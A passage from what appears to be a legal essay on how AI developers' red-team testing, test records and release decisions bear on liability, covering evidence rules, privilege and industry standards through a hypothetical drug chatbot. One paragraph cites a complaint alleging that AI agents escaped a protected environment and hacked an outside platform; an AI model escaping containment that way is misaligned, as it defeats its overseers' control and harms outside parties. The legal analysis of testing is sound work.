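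If someone sued OpenAI over another model, the company could cite its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 as evidence that its tests affect what it releases. Giving up a planned launch is expensive, so the decision is more persuasive than a written policy. It is weaker evidence about the model in the lawsuit, which OpenAI may have tested differently and held to a different standard. A plaintiff could also ask for the GPT-6.1 results and compare them with those of models that OpenAI released. If an earlier model had failed just as badly, holding back GPT-6.1 would make the earlier release look worse. The results also put OpenAI on notice to look for the same problems in later models, especially any that share the same training.

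### From a failed test to a release decision

No court has said how an AI developer should respond to a failed test, but the cases suggest a sequence of steps. The eleven harmful answers in the drug example can illustrate them.

The developer should first work out how serious the failures are. Suppose that eight of the answers left out a warning about drowsiness and three recommended a dose that could kill. The eight can perhaps wait for the next round of training. If the model is already in use, the developer should act on the three the same day, for example by blocking questions about those drugs, even if the cause is still unknown. The developer should also consider who would type such a prompt. A failure is more urgent if a confused patient might ask the question than if an expert took a week to devise it.

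Next, the testers should find out how far the problem extends. The *Toolworks* underwriters asked about all the contracts with manufacturers, although they had found a problem with only one. In the drug example, the testers would try other drugs, other languages, longer conversations and any older models still on sale. Nomura, by contrast, never enlarged its samples from the large pools, however poor the results were.

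A developer that looks further may find more failures that a plaintiff can use. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought against five leading AI companies, alleges that AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked into an outside platform. It also cites reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. If those reports are accurate, the larger numbers came from the companies' own investigations. Still, a company that stopped at the first incident would have left the others uncorrected and would find it harder to explain the next one.

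The engineers then have to fix the problem or limit the harm it can do. Ford did good engineering when it tested modified vehicles and learned which changes worked, but the tests hurt it in court because it then sold the car unmodified. A developer that tries three filters and rejects them all should expect to be asked why it rejected the best one. If nothing works, the developer can still keep the model from addressing the subject or delay the release.

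The retest needs fresh attacks, and enough of them. Suppose the fix only halves the original failure rate of 2.75 per cent, to 1.375 per cent. The chance that 100 new and independent prompts would all come out clean is

(1 − 0.01375)^100 ≈ 0.25,

so one time in four, the developer would see a perfect result from a fix that had left half the problem in place. With 400 new prompts, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent.

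Finally, somebody with the authority to stop the release has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the record should show who decided, what results they had seen, and which alternatives they rejected and why. Two Ford engineers had told Copp that they knew about the fuel tank but were powerless to change it. The court attributed the decision to those who had that power, and warned that a company can't escape liability by giving a crucial decision to somebody with a junior title.

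Keeping no record of any of this might not protect a developer, even if its lawyer advises it. Ford's engineers and managers signed off on the Pinto at every level up to the executives who approved it, and those approvals helped to show who had made the decision. But much of the evidence that they knew about the danger was circumstantial, and the jury believed it anyway. Without a record, Ford would still have faced Copp's testimony, with less evidence to answer it. The reasons for a decision are the riskiest part to write down. A written Hand formula calculation might be evidence of care, but the reputation of the Pinto memorandum suggests that jurors might react badly to one. Whether privilege would keep such a document out of court is a separate question.

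### Does the law reward not looking?

If a test record can prove that a developer knew about a failure, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, a developer might decide it is safer not to test. The strength of this argument depends on how the law treats a developer that never tested.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a certain fault, and a test that costs $300,000 always finds the fault if it is there. Fixing the fault costs $500,000. If the developer releases the model with the fault, victims will win $20 million in compensation, plus $20 million in punitive damages if the developer knew about it. If there is no fix, withholding the model costs $30 million in lost profit. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

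| What the developer does | If the law penalises only known faults | If there is also a duty to test | If it also treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Tests, and fixes any fault | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tests, and withholds a model it cannot fix | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tests, and releases the fault anyway | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

American law can penalise a manufacturer for faults it didn't know about, so a developer can't rely on avoiding liability by not testing. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a worker made ill by asbestos insulation. It held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they had a duty to test their products, with more research required for greater dangers. There was evidence that none of them had ever tested the insulation's effects on the people who installed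 it. The case concerned the failure to warn users, but the reasoning also fits negligence. In strict product liability, a plaintiff often doesn't have to prove knowledge at all, so not testing protects the developer even less.

A duty to test makes testing the better choice for a developer that can fix the faults it finds, but a developer that expects faults it can't fix still has an incentive not to test. In the table, if the developer expects to have to withhold the model, not testing costs it $2 million and testing costs it $3.3 million. This is a serious problem for AI because many known weaknesses have no reliable fix.

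The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses the incentive to avoid testing. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This was a patent case, but a court deciding whether a developer had consciously disregarded a danger could use a similar test. The developer would then risk punitive damages whether or not it tested for the danger, and withholding the model would cost less than staying ignorant.

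The calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only half did, not testing would cost $2 million even with wilful blindness, and would again be cheaper than testing. Wilful blindness is also hard to prove, because most developers that skip a test will say they thought it unnecessary. The Raine complaint, for example, describes single-prompt tests. If OpenAI tested only short exchanges because nobody thought of longer ones, that may be a failure of coverage and evidence of negligence. To prove wilful blindness, the family would need more evidence, such as a message showing that a manager cancelled tests of longer conversations because he expected the model to fail them.

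## Documentation: what the record must contain, and whether it can be used

A manager's message cancelling a test can show what he feared, but only if someone kept it and a judge admits it as evidence. The same is true of evidence in the developer's favour. A developer that wants to prove it took reasonable care needs records it can use to answer the obvious questions about its testing, and it must be willing to give those records to the plaintiffs.

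### Writing it down before the release

Judges trust a record more when its author wrote it before knowing the outcome. An engineer who writes in April that the remaining risk is low because a filter catches misspelled drug names isn't trying to win a lawsuit. If she first gives that reason in testimony two years later, the family's lawyer will suggest that she thought of it after the death. A late explanation is also poor evidence of what anybody knew at release. Nomura's calculations failed in court partly because nobody claimed to have made them before the sales.

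Some entries should be written before testing begins. Kaur recommends that developers register four things before they decide on a release: the kinds of harm they will test for, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, how they will choose prompts, and what results would change the decision. Otherwise a developer can test for ten harms, get bad results on two, and later say that the other eight were the purpose of the testing. Kaur has a public register in mind, but an internal file with reliable dates would serve a court nearly as well. If the testers depart from the plan, they should write down why, because failing to follow a plan can count against the developer, as it did against Peat Marwick in *BarChris*.

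### What the file should contain

Kaur offers a reporting template with 22 entries, which a developer would complete once for each kind of harm and each model. Most of the entries are statistical, and Kaur argues that a developer already has the necessary data when it runs the tests. A court would also want to know who ran the tests, who disagreed and who approved the release. The table shows a made-up record of the drug chatbot's retest that includes both kinds of information.

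| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 3.2, saved 14 May; system prompt 7; filter 4; memory off; codes for each file attached |
| Harm and threat model | Dangerous drug mixtures; a confused adult patient who means no harm |
| Testers and access | Two staff pharmacists and a contractor, with an ordinary user's access, 15 to 29 May |
| Procedure | 520 new prompts, all written before the run; one answer to each |
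| Attempts and failures | 520 prompts, 0 with a harmful answer |
| Near-duplicates | Families of about 25 prompts; correlation of 0.1, estimated from earlier rounds |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.57 per cent if the prompts are independent; 1.2 per cent allowing for near-duplicates |
| Scoring rule | Rubric of 2 April: a dangerous dose counts as harmful even with a warning; two pharmacists score every answer |
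| Check on the method | The same prompts drew 14 harmful answers from the version before the fix |
| Earlier findings and fixes | 11 failures in 400 prompts; model retrained 28 April; filter changed 9 May |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; conversations of more than ten turns |
| Dissent | One pharmacist wanted Spanish tests before release |
| Decision | On 4 June the head of product, who had read the full report, approved release in English only |

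The check on the method, which shows whether the prompts can expose a faulty model, is easy to leave out. Kaur writes that developers routinely build faulty reference models for this check but almost never report those models' scores. The template also includes an entry for how often the method breaks an acceptable model. This developer did not measure that, and the full record should include that fact.

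The file should also state how the developer calculated each figure. The bound of 1.2 per cent comes from a beta-binomial model, one of the methods Kaur recommends when prompts resemble one another. The quicker design-effect correction gives about 2 per cent on the same data. An expert for the family would probably notice if the developer switched methods between versions.

To record fixes, Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a weakness with no known fix as a class, and each attack that exploits it as a separate item. The developer can then close the entry for one attack without appearing to claim that it has fixed the underlying weakness.

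Developers' public reports contain much less than this. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and attempts. None of the disclosures described how far the prompts depended on one another.

Exact numbers can mislead if they count different things. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model described 328 prompts, four of which produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever any of its five responses was harmful, there could have been anywhere from four to twenty harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, so the missing count of harmful responses is the one that matters to them, though Anthropic may well have it on file.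 A developer that keeps every raw output can recount the failures when a court asks and rescore the outputs if someone challenges the rubric.

### Getting the file before a jury

A developer that offers its own test log at trial will face the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom when a party offers them to prove that they are true. The log records that testers tried 520 prompts and saw no harmful answers, but the family can't cross-examine a document to check whether that is accurate.

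Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for business records. Somebody with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events it describes. The company must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must be its regular practice. A witness or a written certification must establish all this, and the judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way the company made it is untrustworthy. If a developer red-teams every model and logs the tests as it runs them, the log should usually qualify, but a report written from memory months later may not.

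Whether a record is admissible also depends on why it was made. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered as evidence a statement that its train driver, who had since died, gave after a crossing accident. The US Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because such reports were mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains.

The family can use the log against the developer without meeting the conditions for business records, because a company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The developer's one other route is to offer the report to show what the head of product had read when she approved the release, which is relevant to whether she acted reasonably even if the report was wrong. The judge would then tell the jury not to treat the report as proof of the test results.

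Most jurors will need an expert to explain the numbers. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that her opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the leading case on expert evidence, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control it, and how widely specialists accept it. Red teaming would do well on testability. Its error rate is harder to establish because it depends on how often the grader misses a harmful answer, and many test records will not include that figure.

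A judge could exclude testimony from the developer's expert that 520 prompts without a failure prove the chatbot safe, because the data do not support that claim. The expert could probably testify that the results put the failure rate for such prompts below 1.2 per cent, and explain her assumptions. She could not tell the jury that the developer had therefore met its legal duty. Under *U.S. v. Bilzerian* (Cardamone, 1991), experts may help jurors understand the facts but may not state ultimate legal conclusions.

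These are the federal rules. State courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, have their own versions, and some differ in ways that could decide a case.

### Repairs and tests after the injury

Companies might hesitate to fix a dangerous product if the fix could be used to prove that the product had been dangerous. Rule 407 therefore bars evidence of later repairs when a party offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule covers a repair only if it came after the injury and would have made that injury less likely.

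In the drug example, the developer retrained the model in April and released it in June. Suppose the patient dies in August, and in September the developer tests the chatbot again and adds a filter. Rule 407 covers the September filter but not the April retraining, which came before the death. The family can still mention the filter for other purposes, such as contradicting a developer's witness who testifies that no filter could have stopped the answer.

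The September test is less certain to be excluded. A test makes nobody safer until someone acts on the result, and several federal appeals courts have refused to treat tests and investigations as repairs. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), one such court allowed evidence of a stress test the manufacturer ran after a crash. But in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles*, decided the same year, another appeals court treated a police department's internal investigation as part of its remedial measures. The developer should assume that a jury may see the September results but not evidence of the filter. If one report describes both, the judge can order the passages about the filter blacked out.

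Federal courts have generally held that Rule 407 protects only the party that made the repair, so if the family sues a hospital over the same death, they might be able to use the developer's new filter as evidence against the hospital. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability.

### Missing and selective logs

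A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. For electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what happens if it fails. The rule applies only if the company did not take reasonable steps to keep the data and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the lawyers tell the jury about the missing files. The judge can impose severe sanctions, such as instructing the jury that it may presume the files were unfavourable to the company, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard.

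A developer that deletes test outputs every ninety days to save storage has therefore probably not broken this rule, as long as it stops deleting them when it learns of the patient's death, but it may still lose the case for lack of evidence.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes extending adverse inferences to agent logs that a company never kept, without Rule 37(e)'s requirement of intent. Whoever controls the logging would have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state, and courts would treat gaps as evidence of a defective design. A court could then check whether the step that caused the damage followed from the user's goal, whether the agent had permission for it, and whether anyone had confirmed it.

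The proposal makes some sense, because only the company that designs the log can prevent gaps in it. But there are innocent reasons to record less. A developer of a medical chatbot might store few conversations because patients want privacy, and a court that punished it for doing so would encourage every rival to store more. The proposal concerns agents in use, whereas pre-release tests involve no patients, so a developer has fewer excuses for not keeping records of them.

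Selective records are a subtler problem. Suppose the testers ran a set of 520 prompts three times and the developer offers only the clean run. Under Rule 106, the family can insist that the jury also see any other part of the record, or any related record, that in fairness it should consider at the same time. That works only if records of the other two runs still exist. A developer can protect itself by numbering every run when it starts, including runs that crash, so that a missing record leaves a visible gap that someone has to explain.

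### Investigations commissioned through lawyers

All of this assumes that the family can obtain the file. A developer that wants to keep it secret might ask its law firm to hire the red team, hoping that one of two protections applies. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. Companies have tried this with data breach investigations and have mostly failed.

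Capital One, a bank, had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to any cyberattack. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a data breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The three then signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same kinds of work but report to the lawyers. The bank had classed Mandiant's fee as a "business critical" expense, and it later relabelled payments from its cybersecurity budget as legal costs. Mandiant's report eventually went to about fifty employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

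In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), Judge Anthony Trenga of the federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to its customers' lawyers. Everyone agreed that the bank expected to be sued when Mandiant started work, but the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have written much the same report without the threat of a lawsuit. The nearly identical contracts suggested that it would have. Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to drop the security firms that knew their systems, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. Trenga replied that companies could still protect an investigation from disclosure by using a different firm, a different team or a different scope of work.

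Clark Hill, a law firm, claimed to have done something like that. Hackers attacked it in 2017 and published information about a client, Guo Wengui, who sued. The firm said that its usual security company had investigated for business purposes, while its outside lawyers had separately hired the consultants Duff & Phelps to help prepare for litigation. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021), Judge James Boasberg found little sign of the first investigation. The usual company had apparently produced no findings, and Clark Hill had told Guo that its whole understanding of the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. The firm had also shared the Duff & Phelps report, which included pages of advice on improving security, with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that the firm had "papered" the arrangement through its lawyers and had wanted the consultants' security expertise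 rather than legal advice.

The convenience-store chain Rutter's lost for a simpler reason. Its lawyers hired the investigators the day after a security alert, but the contract said their purpose was to find out whether a breach had happened. The executive who signed it testified that he had not been thinking about lawsuits. The court held in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021) that a company could hardly have expected to be sued over a breach it did not yet know about.

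McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim* reports that only a handful of companies had by then protected such investigations as work product. Red teaming has a weaker claim to that protection than these investigations do. It is done before release, when nobody has been hurt, and mainly to help engineers improve the model. If the developer has publicly promised to test every model, it will struggle to argue that it tested this one because it expected a lawsuit.

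Some companies have asked for a separate privilege for self-critical analysis, arguing that people won't examine their own mistakes candidly if a plaintiff can read the results. A federal court in Washington, D.C. recognized a version of this privilege in 1970 for a hospital's reviews of patient care, but most courts have been unwilling to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good cause to prevent accidents whether or not the reviews stay confidential. A developer therefore can't count on this privilege when planning its testing, although a legislature could create a stronger one.

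### Using an investigation and withholding it

If a developer manages to keep its test report privileged, it can't tell the jury how careful the tests were while withholding the report.

The leading case is *Bilzerian*, a 1991 criminal appeal. Paul Bilzerian had raised millions of dollars from investors to buy shares, and told the SEC that he was using "personal funds". He wanted to testify that he had thought this description lawful, without being asked what his lawyer had told him. The trial judge refused to guarantee that, and the Second Circuit upheld the ruling. It held that attorney-client privilege "cannot at once be used as a shield and a sword", and that testimony about his beliefs would have put his lawyer's advice in issue.

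The rule applies even to a defendant who never mentions a lawyer. *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension and Retirement System v. Elon R. Musk* (Gorenstein, 2025) concerned a claim that Musk disclosed his purchases of Twitter shares too late. Musk wanted to argue that, after he first consulted lawyers about disclosure, he believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. Judge Gorenstein ruled that this argument would waive the privilege and that Musk had to choose between them before the exchange of evidence ended. Musk kept the privilege, so he could not make the argument.

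*Bilzerian* and *Musk* concerned beliefs about the law. *Angelone v. Xerox Corporation* (2011), in which a manager sued over sexual harassment, is closer to red teaming. Xerox pleaded that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct any harassment. It produced the final report of its internal investigation but withheld the notes and drafts. Judge Jonathan Feldman ordered it to hand over everything it had considered, prepared or reviewed in producing the report. Documents created after the report stayed protected unless Xerox relied on them at trial. Iowa's Supreme Court ruled similarly, according to Justia's summary, that an employer that relied on its lawyer's investigation had to hand over the lawyer's notes, but not documents recording the lawyer's own opinions.

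A developer does not waive privilege over its lawyers' advice simply by denying a claim. OpenAI deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, and authors suing it for copyright infringement wanted to know what its lawyers had said about the deletion. JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved* explains that a magistrate judge found OpenAI had waived its privilege, partly by denying that any infringement was wilful. Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) reversed her ruling. A developer can therefore deny that it was negligent and keep its lawyers' advice secret, provided that it doesn't offer the privileged work as proof.

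### When the law firm hires the red team

In the drug example, suppose the developer's law firm hired the testers, received their report and passed it to the company. After the death, the family asks for the report.

The developer will probably lose the argument over privilege. If it tested its last four models in much the same way without lawyers, the family will say, as Capital One's customers did, that only the report's addressee has changed. If the developer loses, it must hand over the report. It may also find the report harder to use as evidence, because after arguing that it commissioned the tests for litigation, it will have trouble persuading the judge that the log is an ordinary business record.

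If the developer wins its privilege claim, it can still waive the privilege and rely on the tests, but the family will then see the drafts, the notes and probably the emails in which the lawyers narrowed the scope. Otherwise it must keep the report secret and offer no evidence from it. Withholding the report may be tolerable in a negligence case, because the family has the burden of proof. But the family can still question the engineers about what they saw the chatbot do, since privilege protects communications and not the facts. An underwriter pleading the due diligence defence has no real choice, because it must prove its investigation and can't do that with a report it refuses to show.

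The developer could hire an expert to run new tests on a saved copy of the model. The tests might show how often the chatbot fails, but they couldn't show what the developer did before the release.

Keeping a test report secret can also make a model less safe. In 2017, the credit bureau Experian protected a breach report from disclosure, partly because it had kept the full report from the team dealing with the breach. A developer that did the same would be hiding the eleven failures from the engineers who could fix them. Sharing the report with those engineers would weaken the developer's claim to privilege, but withholding it would leave known faults in the model, and the developer would have to explain to a jury why nobody told the engineers.

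A better arrangement would be like the one Target, a retailer, used after its own data breach. One team investigated so that the company could respond, and Target did not claim privilege for that work. A second team helped the lawyers, and in 2015 a court protected most of that team's work. An AI developer could run its red team as ordinary engineering work, keep the records expecting a court to read them, and separately ask its lawyers what the results mean for its liability. The lawyers' answer would be privileged, and the developer could rely on the tests without disclosing that answer.

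### Dangerous material in the file

A red-team file may contain prompts that still defeat the model's safeguards, and answers that explain how to make a poison. That is a legitimate reason for the developer to keep them from the public, but not from the family's lawyers. Under Rule 26(c), a judge who finds good cause can issue a protective order limiting who sees a document and what they may do with it. Capital One had to produce the Mandiant report under such an order, and the published version of Trenga's opinion omits some passages. Boasberg let Clark Hill black out information about its other clients.

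A court order could set different access rules for different parts of the drug file. Both sides' lawyers and clients could read the plan, the counts, the rubric and the sign-off, because none of these would help someone commit a poisoning. Only outside lawyers and approved experts would see the prompts, which experts need to check the developer's scoring or repeat an attack. The experts could read the few answers that would be dangerous for anyone to have on an offline computer at the developer's office, or the judge could appoint a neutral expert to read them and report how harmful they were.

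Secrecy is harder to maintain at trial, because the public has a right to see the evidence a court uses to decide a case. A judge can still seal an exhibit, but needs specific reasons and should seal no more than necessary. The jury in the drug case could probably rely on a pharmacist's testimony that three of the eleven answers recommended a fatal dose, without learning the drug's name or the amount. If the developer argued that those answers were less dangerous than they sounded, the jury might have to read them.

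## Industry practice and technical standards as a measure of care

Once the jurors have seen the test file, they need something to compare it with. The developer will probably argue that it was careful because it tested as thoroughly as its competitors did. In a negligence case, an industry's usual practice, which lawyers call custom, is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a company can follow it and still be negligent.

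### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Each tug lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of rising wind, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard no forecasts because their radios did not work. The masters owned the radios, which the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised.

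Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the B < P × L formula, still ruled against the tugs that lacked them. In his opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), he accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But he thought that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned crews of dangers they could not learn about any other way.

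Lawyers constantly quote that passage, but Hand didn't need to condemn a whole industry, because he found that only some tugs had radios and so there was no custom about them. He wrote that when some companies have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". This narrower point may be more useful against an AI developer. If one developer tests its medical chatbot in twelve languages and its rivals test only in English, the family can point to that developer without having to show that the rest of the industry was careless.

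Hand was also impressed by the masters who took shelter, because he regarded them as impartial experts who had formed their opinions in the same circumstances and acted on them. The closest AI equivalent would be a rival developer that found a similar weakness in its own model and delayed the release before anybody was hurt. A jury might find that decision more convincing than the opinion of an expert the family hired after the death.

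### A standard set by a few firms

Industry custom is weaker evidence of reasonable care when a few companies control it. The leading case on this point concerned Kenneth Ough, an investment banker at Dain Rauscher who worked on ten sales of notes for the city of Anaheim and several California school districts in 1993 and 1994. The issuers put the money into investment pools run by the treasurer of Orange County, Robert Citron, planning to earn more interest than they paid on the notes. The offering documents did not name the pools. Ough relied on credit ratings, Citron's record and statements by local officials, and never asked Citron about his strategy or looked into what the pools held. When interest rates rose in 1994, the pools lost heavily and the county went bankrupt, although the issuers repaid all the notes on time.

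The SEC sued Ough, a banker, and the trial judge ruled for him because he had followed the usual practice in his field. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in *Securities & Exchange Comm'n v. Dain Rauscher* (2001). Judge Thompson held that the test was reasonable prudence and that industry practice was only one factor. He also thought that the parties genuinely disputed what the industry practice was. That dispute is unsurprising, because this type of security was new and the underwriters had borrowed their procedure from ordinary municipal bonds. Ough later consented to an SEC cease-and-desist order.

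The court also warned that when a few firms control an industry's practice, they may engage in a "race to the bottom" and settle on a standard below reasonable care. Judge Cote applied this warning in *Nomura*, the case about mortgage-backed securities. The market was concentrated, and banks often promised lenders they would limit their checks. She concluded that following the industry's standards, if it had any, "may do little" to show that a bank's investigation was adequate.

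The Second Circuit agreed, describing custom as "highly persuasive" but not controlling (opinion hosted by SCOTUSblog, 2018). It considered custom less persuasive where a few participants control the practice or where the practice has not yet survived a judge's scrutiny. According to Pomerantz's *Second Circuit Upholds $806 Million Judgment After Trial Under The Securities Act*, the court called the mortgage-securities industry a "textbook example" of a few firms racing to the bottom.

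It is less clear that the banks met the industry's standards. Some of what Nomura did was common, such as checking loans only once, before buying them. But the head of its checking group had warned colleagues that its way of choosing samples was not standard in the industry and that the industry did not generally consider it effective. Several other banks did use the same computer program as Nomura to choose at least part of their samples. The Second Circuit described RBS's reliance on Nomura's results as common among underwriters, yet the RBS manager in charge told a colleague that he had never seen it done on another deal. *Nomura* therefore doesn't show what would happen to a company that had clearly done more than its competitors.

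In a brief for two trade groups supporting the banks, the law firm Kramer Levin argued that a jury should have heard the evidence about industry practice. The argument has some force, because a jury usually decides what is reasonable, and the Second Circuit itself repeated an earlier warning that courts "will not lightly presume an entire industry negligent".

### Is frontier AI such an industry?

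The handful of companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, also help write the guidance on testing them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes papers on red teaming and safety evaluation. Sharing what they have learned may well help these companies test better, but a plaintiff's lawyer would tell the jury that the defendants wrote the standard they wanted to be judged by.

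There is also some written evidence that one developer's standards can depend on another's. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change, to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions make the provision easier to defend, because without them it would describe the process that worried the court in *Dain Rauscher*.

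Investors could not read the mortgage banks' loan files, but anyone can attack a chatbot after its release and publish the results. A developer with much weaker safeguards than its rivals is therefore likely to be found out. But outsiders can't see how long the developer tested the model or what its tests left out, and users are already exposed to a weakness by the time outsiders find it.

The warning in *Dain Rauscher* calls for caution but does not create a presumption that every concentrated industry is careless. The family would still need evidence that developers' usual testing was inadequate. An inexpensive test that all of them skipped would help, as would an email showing that a manager shortened the testing because a rival had. The Second Circuit's second reason for doubting custom applies more directly, because no court appears to have examined the industry's red-teaming practice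 yet.

The warning also applies less strongly to deployers, because there are thousands of hospitals and no small group of them controls how the others choose software. If most hospitals had their pharmacists test a medical chatbot before using it, a jury would have good reason to treat that practice as the measure of care. But there may be no settled practice for a new kind of chatbot.

In *Walters*, the Georgia defamation case, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output, and the plaintiff did not rebut this. A better-prepared plaintiff could argue that leading the industry does not prove reasonable care if the whole industry's precautions are inadequate.

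### Why accountants get more deference

In some fields, courts let the profession set the standard. Judge McLean held in *BarChris* that accountants should not have to meet a higher standard than their profession recognises, and the auditor lost because its work fell short of even that. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *SEC v. Arthur Young* (1979), holding that an accountant does not guarantee her reports and need only act honestly, in good faith and with reasonable care in meeting her professional obligations. The same court quoted that rule again in a 2025 case listed by Go Syfert, a database of court decisions. In *Dain Rauscher*, though, the court did not think the rule required it to treat industry practice as decisive for underwriters.

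One reason to defer to accountants is that they have agreed standards and licences they can lose. Red-teamers have neither. Another reason is that jurors can't easily judge technical work. This second reason applies to some parts of red teaming, such as whether the testers chose a sound statistical method, but jurors need no training to understand that nobody tested the chatbot in Spanish.

Courts can refuse to defer even to a profession's customs. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had followed their profession's standard practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma. The Washington Supreme Court held them negligent as a matter of law because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The decision is unusual, and most states still give medical custom great weight. But many automated tests of a chatbot are also simple and cheap, so a family's lawyer would probably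 cite the case.

### What the published standards require

Technical standards could give courts a more precise measure of care than general descriptions of industry practice. The best known in the United States come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework and the companion profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) are both voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and companies can pay an outside firm to certify that they meet them.

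| Text | Coverage | Independence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, version 1.0 (January 2023) | Test in conditions similar to actual use, and state the limits of the results | Involve outside assessors, or staff who were not front-line developers of the system | Document the test sets, measurements and tools |
| NIST generative AI profile (July 2024) | Do not generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests | People running red-team and similar exercises should not be developing the same model | Share results with those who can approve the release |
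| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | The company defines its own tests and the criteria for using them | Internal auditors of the management system must be impartial | Document the testing measures |

None of the three sets a minimum number of test prompts, a list of languages or an acceptable failure rate. ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to misunderstand. A certificate means that the company manages its AI work in the required way, not that any of its models passed a test, so a hospital would be wrong to accept one as proof that a chatbot is safe.

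More specific guidance has begun to appear. NIST issued a second draft on managing the misuse of powerful models in January 2025. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a draft on choosing and running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. That draft would help a court judge the statistics in a test file, but it leaves out much of what a red team does because benchmarks use fixed questions. The international bodies have also been working on a document about red teaming, in a series on testing AI.

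Courts will have to check which version of NIST's AI framework existed when the developer released its model. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Later changes do not make a developer careless for having followed the 2023 text in 2024, and a recommendation that NIST later dropped may still have been good advice.

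The drug chatbot's retest shows how little these texts settle. The developer followed NIST's advice on independence by using two pharmacists who had not built the model, although both worked for the company. Its file recorded the prompts, the scoring rule and the untested languages, and the person who approved the release had read the full report. The developer could fairly say that it had followed NIST's recommendations on these points, but the jury could not tell from them whether 520 prompts were enough.

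Mukherjee and Chang think documented adherence to the NIST framework could be powerful evidence for a developer. They cite a product liability rule under which courts consider whether a product complied with safety statutes and regulations. The NIST framework is neither a statute nor a regulation, so the comparison probably overstates its weight. They also cite *T. J. Hooper* as a caution, and later courts have applied the same reasoning to written standards. One case on Go Syfert's list of those citing *T. J. Hooper* quotes a federal appeals court's remark that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" in negligence.

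### Skipping the tests and doing them

Mukherjee and Chang argue that skipping red teaming is evidence of negligence because red teaming remains, by custom, the industry's standard of care. They note that the executive order calling for red-teaming guidelines was rescinded in January 2025, but argue that the practice has continued. They rely mainly on the NIST framework and a 2023 White House announcement that leading AI companies had committed to internal and external testing.

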